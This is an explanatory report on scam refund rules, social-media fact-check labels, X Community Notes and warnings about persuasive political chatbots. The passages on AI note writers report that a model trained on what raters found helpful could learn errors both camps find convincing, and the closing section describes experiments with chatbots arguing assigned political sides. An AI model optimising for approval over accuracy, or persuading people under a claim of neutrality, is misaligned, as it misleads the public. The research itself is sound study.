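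The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), objected that APP fraud had risen by 19% in 2025. It counts claims by the date the bank closed them, and includes business and international payments that the refund rules don't cover. Many of the investment scams in its 2025 figures probably began before the rules took effect, so the 19% rise doesn't show that the rules failed. But UK Finance is right that the evaluation undercounts scams that take a long time to come to light. Romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realize they are being scammed, and many investment scam victims take more than a year to report the fraud, so the 21% fall is mainly evidence about scams that victims discover quickly.

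Warnings were already common in 2023, when customers lost £460 million, so the fall came on top of whatever losses those warnings were preventing. Measures other than warnings can't take all the credit for it, because many firms responded to the new rules by targeting their warnings better, and some added staff to talk to customers. But firms most often reported better monitoring of payments and accounts, on both the sending and the receiving side. Catching a mule account works even when the scammer has fully convinced the victim, which is when prompts are weakest. Making banks pay probably did more than another round of warnings would have, largely because it gave them a reason to use every available measure, including better warnings. The data can't show how much each measure contributed.

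There is little sign that customers changed their behavior. Only 24% knew about the refund rules, and Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in consumer behavior had affected reported fraud.

Refunds also help victims when prevention fails. The share of losses that customers got back rose from 54% to 65%, an increase worth about £39 million a year to them. Which? puts the rate at 97% for claims that the rules cover. The overall rate is lower largely because the rules exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, payments abroad and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

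Criminals can switch to payments that the rules exclude. Scams using international payments increased by about £39 million a year after the rules took effect, though Frontier couldn't tell how much of that increase the rules had caused. It put firms' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rules caused the whole increase in international scams, and if slow scams fell as much as fast ones, the net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

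## Fact-check labels on social media posts

Someone who shares a false post usually loses nothing, because most of the harm falls on the people who believe it, whereas a customer who dismisses a correct scam warning from their bank may lose their own savings. A fact-check label therefore can't appeal to self-interest in the way a scam warning can, except that people may not want their friends to see them sharing something marked false.

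### How a fact-check becomes a label

Outside fact-checkers review posts on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. They may call sources, consult public data or authenticate an image before rating a post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True, according to Meta's *How fact checking works*. Meta acts most strongly on posts rated False or Altered, and it does not label posts rated Satire or True.

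The simplest label is a note beside the post, which leaves the post readable. A stronger version covers the post until the user clicks to reveal it. Platforms can also show a prompt when someone presses "share", telling them about the fact-check and asking whether they want to continue. A note mainly affects what readers believe, while a cover also affects whether they look at the post. The 95% figure that Facebook published in 2020 measured viewing, so it doesn't show how labels affect sharing.

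Meta also uses a "false" rating as a signal to show the post to fewer people, though it hasn't disclosed exactly how, according to Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. When a labeled post spreads less, researchers therefore can't easily tell whether people chose not to share it or never saw it. Meta ended its US fact-checking program in January 2025 in favor of notes written by users. It kept the program elsewhere and renewed many fact-checkers' contracts to the end of 2026, often for much less money.

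### Twenty-one survey experiments

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on labels, pooling 21 online experiments with 14,133 Americans. Each participant saw 12 to 36 news posts, some true and some false. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no labels or labels on most of the false posts. In ten experiments, participants rated the posts' accuracy, and in the other eleven they said whether they would share them.

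Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and intended sharing by 24.7%. Both are relative reductions, so the practical effect on sharing depends on how often people would share false headlines without labels. In an experiment in *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), people who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. A 24.7% reduction would lower that to 22.4%, a drop of about 7 percentage points.

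Martel and Rand also measured trust in fact-checkers, using eight questions. Participants further to the political right trusted fact-checkers less. Among the least trusting participants, labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and intended sharing by 16.7%. From the same 29.8% starting point, the cut in sharing would be about 5 percentage points. Some researchers had feared that labels would have no effect on people who distrust fact-checkers, or would even make them believe the post more.

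The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the research, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), suggests several reasons why labels may affect even people who distrust fact-checkers. People may respect fact-checkers' skill but object to which claims they choose to check. Some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly because their party's leaders do. Others may worry about their reputation. Labels reduced the least trusting people's intention to share more than their belief, while the reverse was true of participants overall. This fits the reputation explanation, but it is only a hint because different people answered the questions about belief and sharing.

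The summary describes the result as a gap between what people report about themselves and their "actual behavior". But nobody in the experiments posted anything, so both measures were self-reports.

Some individual studies have found no benefit. Zhang, a communication researcher at the University of Iowa, tested two kinds of Twitter label on misinformation about immigration, and neither directly affected how credible people found the post or whether they intended to share it. One null result doesn't outweigh 21 pooled experiments, but their average covers different labels and topics, and the effect may vary widely among them.

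### From intentions to real shares

Survey participants have to answer a question about each post, so they look at posts they might have scrolled past in a feed. They also finish in one sitting, too soon to get used to the labels or forget them. They see labels on a high proportion of the false posts, while fact-checkers on a real platform check only a small share of them.

Pennycook and colleagues defend relying on stated intentions by citing earlier research in which the headlines that survey participants most wanted to share also got the most shares on Twitter. That is a good reason to think surveys can rank headlines by popularity, but it doesn't show that a label that cuts intended sharing by a quarter would cut real sharing by as much.

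Research on "inoculation", which uses games or short videos to teach people manipulation techniques before they meet them, suggests caution in assuming that experimental results will hold on real platforms. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation consistently helped people tell reliable from unreliable news. But *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reported null results from two field studies of real sharing. Labels may hold up better on real platforms because people see them when deciding whether to share something, whereas they see an inoculation video well before.

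*Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es and updated in March 2026, collects several figures that platforms have published on prompts shown before users share a post. At least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who are about to share a post decide not to after a prompt tells them that a fact-checker has found it false. In Spain the figure is 59%. TikTok reported an average of 30.95% across the European Economic Area for the first half of 2025. Its prompt calls the video "unverified", a weaker claim than "false", which may explain part of the difference. Maldita.es takes part in Meta's fact-checking program, so it has an interest in the figures being high.

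These adherence rates have no comparison group but, like those for browser warnings, they count only people who had already tried to go ahead. If 10 of every 100 people would have changed their minds anyway, Meta's prompt stopped 43 of the other 90, or about 48%. That is roughly twice the reduction in the surveys.

However, the figures don't separate the effect of the fact-check from the effect of being interrupted. Any extra step will stop some people who were sharing on impulse. A platform could measure this by showing a random group of users a prompt that only asked "Do you want to share this post?" The figures would also miss anyone who decided not to share a post but repeated its claim in their own words.

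### What fact-checks did on Facebook

The best field evidence comes from a partnership between economists and the French news agency AFP, the world's largest fact-checking organization. One of the researchers worked in AFP's fact-checking unit for 18 months from December 2021 and recorded 944 false or doubtful stories that came up there. AFP published fact-checks of some but not others, for example because it ran out of time or couldn't find definitive evidence.

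*Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) measured how the circulation of fact-checked stories changed after the fact-check came out, and subtracted the change in similar stories that AFP had left unchecked. This method, difference-in-differences, accounts for the fact that most stories fade anyway. A fact-check reduced a story's circulation on Facebook by about 8%, and the whole effect came from stories rated "False".

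The method assumes that the two groups of stories would have spread similarly without the fact-checks. This is more plausible for stories AFP didn't check for lack of time, which is close to random, than for those it didn't check for lack of evidence. A story that nobody can disprove might keep circulating for longer.

The 8% reflects both the label and Meta's reduced distribution, since the same rating triggers both. But Cagé and colleagues also found changes in what users themselves did. Fact-checks more than doubled the rate at which people deleted their posts about the story, and people whose posts were part of a checked story became less likely to share misinformation later. Some may have deleted posts to avoid a penalty from Meta rather than because they accepted the correction. Still, the drop in later sharing, observed on a real platform, is one of the few signs that a fact-check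 can affect what people do beyond the post in question.

An 8% fall in circulation is compatible with a much larger effect on each person who sees a label. Fact-checkers need time to work, and in 2017 Facebook took more than three days to attach a label after they had finished, according to a leaked email that Pennycook and colleagues cite. If 40% of a story's shares would come after the label appeared, and the label prevented 24.7% of those, total shares would fall by about 10%. If the label reached only half of the copies, they would fall by about 5%. The 40% is invented, but the calculation suggests that faster labeling could do as much good as more persuasive labels.

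### The implied truth effect

Labels on some false posts can make other false posts look more believable. Imagine 100 posts, half of them true. Fact-checkers look at 30% of the posts and label the 15 false ones they find. Of the 85 unlabeled posts, 50 are true, so the chance that an unlabeled post is true has risen from 50% to 59%. In general, if fact-checkers make no mistakes,

**chance that an unlabeled post is true = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))**

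where p is the share of all posts that are true and c is the share that fact-checkers have examined. A reader who trusts unlabeled posts a little more is reasoning correctly about posts in general. For a false post that the fact-checkers haven't reached, the same reasoning leads the reader astray.

Pennycook and colleagues, who named this the implied truth effect, used a fuller version of this model that allows for fact-checkers' errors. They tested it in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. A randomly chosen group saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time, on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who saw no tags gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220. The group that saw tags gave the tagged headlines an average of 0.187 and the untagged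 false ones 0.229. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people who share political content said whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw no stamps. A second saw a prominent red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true ones.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
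|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

Stamping some false headlines "FALSE" lowered willingness to share them by 13.7 points but raised willingness to share unstamped false headlines by 6.4 points. The stamp worked better on headlines that suited the reader's own politics, which readers were more willing to share to begin with. This is evidence against the idea that people reject corrections unwelcome to their side.

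With these numbers, labels reduce the total sharing of false posts only if fact-checkers label more than about 32% of them. If they label a share *t*, average sharing falls by 13.7 × *t* percentage points because of the labeled posts and rises by 6.4 × (1 − *t*) points because of the unlabeled ones. In the experiment, 75% of false headlines had labels, and the average willingness to share false headlines fell from 29.8% to about 21%. If only 5% had labels and the effects stayed the same size, it would rise from 29.8% to about 35%.

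The size of the effects would probably change. Pennycook and colleagues had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. If half of all posts are true, the formula above gives an unlabeled post an 80% chance of being true. If fact-checkers had examined only 2%, the chance would be 50.5%, and a reader who knew this would have almost no reason to trust a post more for being unlabeled. Pennycook and colleagues make a similar point. The danger is that readers don't know how little gets checked. The instructions in the second experiment stated that headlines could be unstamped because nobody had checked them, yet 38% of the people who saw only "FALSE" stamps said that the unstamped headlines had passed a check.

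Other researchers have failed to find the effect. In a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues, quoted by Maldita.es, labels reading "Disputed" or "Rated as false" did not change how accurate people thought unlabeled headlines were. An effect as small as the one in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, about a hundredth of the scale, would be easy to miss. The effect probably exists when people believe that most posts have been checked, but its size on real platforms is unknown because no field study has measured it there the way Cagé and colleagues measured circulation.

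The "TRUE" stamps removed the effect, but they also reduced people's willingness to share true headlines that had no stamp, from 40.9% to 35.2%. A platform that adopted this remedy would reduce sharing of accurate reporting that fact-checkers hadn't reached yet.

### Better judgment or general doubt

An intervention can lower belief in false news by making people doubt everything, as the scam tips in Kenya roughly did. That would add to the mistake people already make more often, which is doubting true news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. But they were better at recognizing false news as false than at recognizing true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. The participants judged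 headlines that researchers had picked, so the balance of errors might differ in an ordinary feed.

Researchers usually measure discernment by subtracting the average rating of false news from that of true news. Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, point out that this score depends on both ability and suspicion. Suppose someone accepts 90% of true headlines and 60% of false ones, a difference of 30 points. If she becomes more suspicious but no better at telling them apart, she might accept 70% of the true and 30% of the false. The difference is now 40 points, and a study would report that her discernment had improved.

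Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. It converts the acceptance rates into *z*-scores, which measure distance from the average on a bell curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell true from false, is

**d′ = z(share of true news accepted) − z(share of false news accepted)**

and comes to about 1.0 for her both before and after. A second number, the response bias, records how readily she says "false", and that is what changed.

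Pfänder and Altay are reanalyzing earlier experiments in this way, including several on labels. In June 2025, with data from only some of the studies, they concluded in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* that it was not yet clear whether such interventions make people better at telling true information from false or just more skeptical.

The results in the table above suggest that labels can improve what people share without teaching them to tell true headlines from false ones. Without stamps, people were willing to share 11 points more of the true headlines than of the false ones. With "FALSE" stamps, the gap grew to about 23 points. Sharing of true headlines also rose, whereas general doubt would have lowered it. But among the headlines without stamps, the gap shrank from 11 points to 8, so people got no better at judging headlines themselves, and a label protects them only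 from the post that carries it. Chrome's new layout similarly made people safer without helping them understand certificates.

### Labels and later corrections

Most research on countering falsehoods has studied corrections that people read after they have taken in the false claim. In their review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) note that far less research has tested labels shown with the claim.

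Evidence on later corrections is mixed. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, but the confidence interval included zero, so the data are compatible with a small benefit or none. Porter and Wood got clearer results in 28 experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. According to Maldita.es, the fact-checks they tested lowered false beliefs by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was still present more than two weeks later. The topics and methods differed, so neither result refutes the other. Both concern beliefs, so they don't show how many people would have acted differently.

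The studies don't establish that labels work better than separate corrections because of their earlier timing. The results are in different units, a percentage cut in belief and an effect in standard deviations, and the experiments on labels mostly used news headlines, about which people may have weaker opinions than about vaccines or climate change. Labels do have the advantage that everyone who sees the post after the fact-check can also see the label. Many people who saw the original post will never come across a separate correction.

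*A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* reports that a label seems to work best immediately after people have read the content, rather than before or while they read it. If that holds on real platforms, it favors showing a prompt just before people share a post, since they have usually read it by then.

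## Community Notes on X

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers do the work that professional fact-checkers do for Facebook's labels. X publishes the volunteers' notes and ratings, along with the code that scores the notes. Outside researchers can therefore see when each note appeared and count reposts before and after. Most studies of labels rely instead on what people say they would share.

### How a note gets onto a post

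Users who join the program, called contributors, propose short notes that correct posts and cite a source. At first only other contributors can see a note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X recalculates its score every hour. If the score is high enough, X displays the note under the post for everyone. Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. It made the notes visible to all US users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December.

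An early version recommended notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, a rule that a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe its replacement, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. The software predicts each rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

**predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)**

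Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's score is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms, and it must reach 0.40. The software infers viewpoints from past ratings alone.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the raters as two camps on either side of a neutral midpoint. Suppose the camps' viewpoints are −1 and +1, all raters are equally generous, and μ is 0.3. Note A gets 100 ratings from the first camp and 10 from the second, while Note B gets 10 from each.

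| | Helpful, first camp | Helpful, second camp | Helpful, all raters | Midpoint of the two camps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 0% | 82% | 45% | 0.15 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but its score is only 0.15, which is the midpoint (0.45) minus μ (0.30). Another hundred supporters from the first camp would barely change that score.

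Note B would still be hidden for now. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the scoring effectively starts every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. With 20 real ratings, Note B's 0.50 shrinks to roughly 0.50 × 20/29, or 0.34. At the same level of support, it would need about 36 real ratings to appear.

This rule results in few false alarms but also a low detection rate. An earlier study found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But an accurate note stays hidden if one camp dislikes it. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) examines this problem on polarizing topics.

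### What people do once a note appears

In a randomized test Twitter ran during the pilot, users who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post than users who saw no note. The test was small, and the company was testing its own product. It also measured individual decisions rather than how far posts spread, so it didn't count the further reposts that may be prevented when someone doesn't share a misleading post with their followers.

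Two larger studies measured how posts spread. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 got a visible note. For each noted post, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the control gained views, likes, replies and reposts at the same pace as the noted post before the note appeared. They then compared the noted post with its control over the next 48 hours.

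| | Reduction after the note | Reduction in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, studied 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched each post that got a visible note with a similar one that didn't, based on features such as topic and the author's following, and used difference-in-differences to compare how reposts changed. Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2%. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth.

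The main weakness of both studies is that raters chose which posts got notes. Posts with failed notes may have been less clearly false, or may have divided people more. News coverage debunking a claim could also lead raters to approve a note and other users to stop sharing the post at the same time. Slaughter and colleagues got similar results when they used only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, and found no effect when they pretended that each note had arrived an hour earlier. Chuai and colleagues found almost no difference in trends before the notes appeared. These checks make it unlikely that selection explains most of the effect, but they can't rule out the effect of news that broke just as a note appeared.

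The 46% and 61% estimates conflict less than they seem to. Chuai's team had estimated reductions of 46% to 55% for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, and its estimates rose over time. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024) also found that notes cut reposts by almost half, in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news*. All three also worked on Chuai's study, so their finding isn't fully independent confirmation.

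X's recommendation algorithm doesn't penalize posts for having notes, so the fall in reposts should reflect users' choices more directly than the 8% fall on Facebook, where Meta also limited distribution. Views also fell, probably in part because fewer people shared the posts. If reposts after the note were 46.1% lower and views 13.5% lower, reposts per view fell by about 38%. That is close to the result of Twitter's randomized test and larger than the 24.7% cut in intended sharing in the survey experiments on labels.

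Chuai and colleagues found that notes had almost identical effects on left-leaning and right-leaning users. Notes cut reposts by 58.6% among users who had interacted with the post's author before, compared with 68.2% among those who had not. A politician with a loyal audience may therefore lose a smaller share of reposts to a note than an unknown account would.

### Authors who delete their posts

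A note can also change what the post's author does. Researchers measured this by comparing deletions of posts whose notes scored just above 0.40, the threshold for public display, with deletions of posts whose notes scored just below it. The notes in both groups are of nearly equal quality, so a jump in deletions above the threshold is probably due to the public display.

Using this method, Chuai and colleagues found that a visible note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* applied the same method to 264,600 posts from mid-2024 and early 2025. Users were 32% more likely to delete a post if it had a public note, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*.

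Odds exaggerate the difference between these results. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the larger study, reports that users had deleted 9.8% of posts without visible notes. Raising the odds by 94.3% brings that to about 17%, which makes deletion nearly 80% more likely, still more than twice the other estimate. The studies cover different periods, and both describe only posts near the cutoff. Chuai and colleagues also couldn't see when users deleted their posts. If a user deletes a post early, its note probably stops collecting ratings and stays below the cutoff, which would make the effect of displaying notes look smaller than it is.

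The Rochester researchers think authors delete posts mainly to protect their reputations. Verified users, who may have more to lose, were particularly quick to delete them.

### Why the total effect is small

Notes usually arrive late. In the 2026 study, the median delay between a post and its visible note was 18.1 hours. The posts had received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. A note can affect only what is left:

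**reduction in total reposts = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note**

Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced reposts by 46.1% after they appeared but by only 11.6% overall, which implies that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened by then.

Suppose a post would get a million views and 1,000 reposts without a note. Half of its remaining views arrive every six hours, so it has 293,000 views after 3 hours, 500,000 after 6 and 823,000 after 15. For simplicity, reposts follow the same curve. The reductions below are those that Slaughter and colleagues found for notes attached in the first 12 hours and between 12 and 23 hours.

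| | Note at 3 hours | Note at 15 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Views before the note | 293,000 | 823,000 |
| Reposts still to come without a note | 707 | 177 |
| Reduction after the note | 49.6% | 44.1% |
| Reposts prevented | 351 | 78 |
| Reduction in total reposts | 35% | 8% |

The two notes are almost equally persuasive, but the earlier one prevents more than four times as many reposts. Among the real posts, too, total reposts fell by 24.9% when the note came within 12 hours, by 12.3% when it came between 12 and 23 hours, and by only 0.1% after 47 hours. Chuai and colleagues estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% instead of 14.9%. Very late notes may even renew attention to a post. Posts that received a note after 47 hours got 13.6% more new views and 27% more new replies than expected.

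*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared posts from before and after the launch and found no significant fall in reposts or likes of misleading posts. Delay also helps explain this apparently contradictory result, because the study counted each post's total reposts and likes, including those from before a note appeared. A large effect after the note can be too small to detect in that total. The study also covered the program's first months, when notes had less effect.

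Most misleading posts never get a visible note. In the 2026 study, every post had at least one proposed note, but only 15% got a visible one. If the posts with visible notes were otherwise typical, a 14.9% reduction in their reposts would lower reposts across the whole group by about 2%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because posts with visible notes tend to spread further. This estimate excludes misleading posts for which nobody proposed a note, and nobody has counted those.

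One remedy is to contact people who saw the post before the note appeared. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* that, as of July 2026, X planned to notify users who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later got a note. Hutchinson (2026) pointed out in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* that X already seemed to do something similar. Such messages could lead people to undo a repost, but wouldn't reach those who had only read the post.

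### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes. Outside developers can connect their own systems, which must pass automatic quality checks before contributors see their notes. X lets a writer submit 50 notes a day if its successes exceed its rejections by 10% of its notes, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%. Human contributors still rate the notes, which carry an AI label, and X uses its usual formula to choose which ones appear.

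In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, but the advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters. However, X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human notes.

The AI notes were written later than the human ones because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the scoring penalizes notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This small advantage in quality didn't significantly change the share of notes that would appear.

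X's own AI writer has done better at getting notes displayed. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program at X's owner, SpaceXAI, report the AI writer's June 2026 results in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). It wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. It uses fewer ratings by withdrawing notes whose early ratings are poor. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the AI writer's remaining note came first 60% of the time.

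The number of notes displayed each day, including those written by humans and by AI, rose by 86% in the program's first year. Without a comparison group, it isn't clear how much of that growth the AI writers caused. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues count these posts as extra coverage, but volunteers might have written notes for some of them later if the AI hadn't already done so. The company reports the number of notes and note views but not reposts, so the effect on sharing still has to be inferred from the older studies.

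AI writers also raise false alarms. When raters found fault with a note, they called it unnecessary 36.6% of the time for Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI often took jokes, satire or opinions literally. Raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often.

But a note can be rated helpful and still be wrong. SpaceXAI trained one of its writing models on what contributors had previously found helpful, which could also teach it to write errors that both camps find convincing. Raters might miss more of these errors if AI writers produced notes faster than people could check them. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. Miller and colleagues say the company's writer has no special access and is subject to the same limits as everyone else's. Even so, one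 company's models now draft about half of the notes the public sees, so a mistake they make repeatedly could appear on many posts.

People can also try to manipulate the ratings. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the outlet's investigation of a "pro-Conservative influence operation" on Community Notes. The formula makes it hard for one camp to get a note published on its own, but a camp can still block a note by rating it unhelpful. Over time, a group could also build a misleading rating history so that the software places its members in the opposite camp.

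### Meta's switch to user notes

The user notes that replaced Meta's US fact-checking program in 2025 cover Facebook, Instagram and Threads and use X's open-source algorithm.

The best argument for the change is that notes can work on people of all political views. Half of US adults, and 70% of Republicans, think professional fact-checkers are biased, according to surveys that Chuai and colleagues cite. Community notes also tend to appear sooner than professional fact-checks. However, labels from professional fact-checkers also reduced belief and intended sharing among people who distrusted fact-checkers, so distrust is a weaker reason for the change than it seems.

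The change also removed the automatic reduction in reach that followed a professional's "false" rating. User notes on Meta's platforms don't trigger one, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). Meta had claimed that labeling and reduced distribution together cut later sharing by about 80%. Volunteers also rely on professionals' work, so the notes may get worse if fact-checkers lose their funding. Miller and colleagues cite *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) for the finding that notes on already documented falsehoods are especially likely to cite fact-checkers.

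Early coverage was very low. Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, reports that only 900 notes became visible in the program's first six months in the United States. Over a similar period, Meta put fact-check labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. The comparison is uneven because one fact-check can lead to labels on many copies of a claim. Even if each fact-check covered 1,000 posts, the labels would represent 35,000 fact-checks, almost 40 times the number of notes. Meta has since said that its notes program is bigger than fact-checking, which Indicator called "not the whole story".

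The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide US vote under the new system. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that users added notes to politicians' posts, but some of these notes weren't fact-checks. A count of notes can therefore overstate how many falsehoods they correct.

None of these figures measures whether false posts now spread further on Facebook. If Meta shared the data, researchers could test this by comparing how far similar false stories spread before and after the switch, both in the United States and in countries that still have professional fact-checking.

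## Warnings about AI chatbots that argue for a political position

Fact-check labels and Community Notes address one claim at a time. A chatbot arguing for a policy can make dozens of claims in 15 minutes, and most of them may be true, so researchers have tested warnings about the chatbot itself. An identity label discloses only that the user is talking to an AI, while an intent warning discloses that the AI is or may be trying to change the user's mind. In experiments so far, identity labels have had no measurable effect on persuasion on average, while intent warnings have reduced it by about half.

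### How far a conversation moves people

The largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model that had been told which side to argue, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 points toward the model's side, compared with people who had no conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first.

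A 10-point shift is an average. Everyone might have moved from 45 to 55, or a few people might have moved a long way while most barely moved, so the shift doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports shifts of about 10 points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than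 one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues also asked the American participants how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot. These are stated intentions, and nobody checked how the participants voted. The researchers had told them beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, which is roughly the opposite of an intent warning, and revealed its instructions only at the end.

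Most of the effect fades. After a month, about a third of the American shift and 36% to 42% of the British shift remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted people again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that reaches voters in the week before an election would lose much less of its effect.

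The same 2026 study also measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more and those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. The researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later and detected neither effect. The experiment included no warning, so it shows that AI persuasion can change behavior but not whether a warning would prevent that.

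### Facts matter more than personal targeting

In experiments, tailoring AI arguments to the individual, the focus of much of the worry about AI persuasion, has produced little or no clear gain in persuasiveness. In the 2025 British experiments, giving the model information about the user added 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

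Whether the chatbot used facts mattered much more. Hackenburg's team randomly assigned models to different persuasion strategies, such as storytelling, appealing to moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Models told to appeal to moral values were less persuasive than those given only the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In Canada, the share of people choosing the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after an ordinary conversation with a chatbot that supported him, but by only 2.5 when the chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence.

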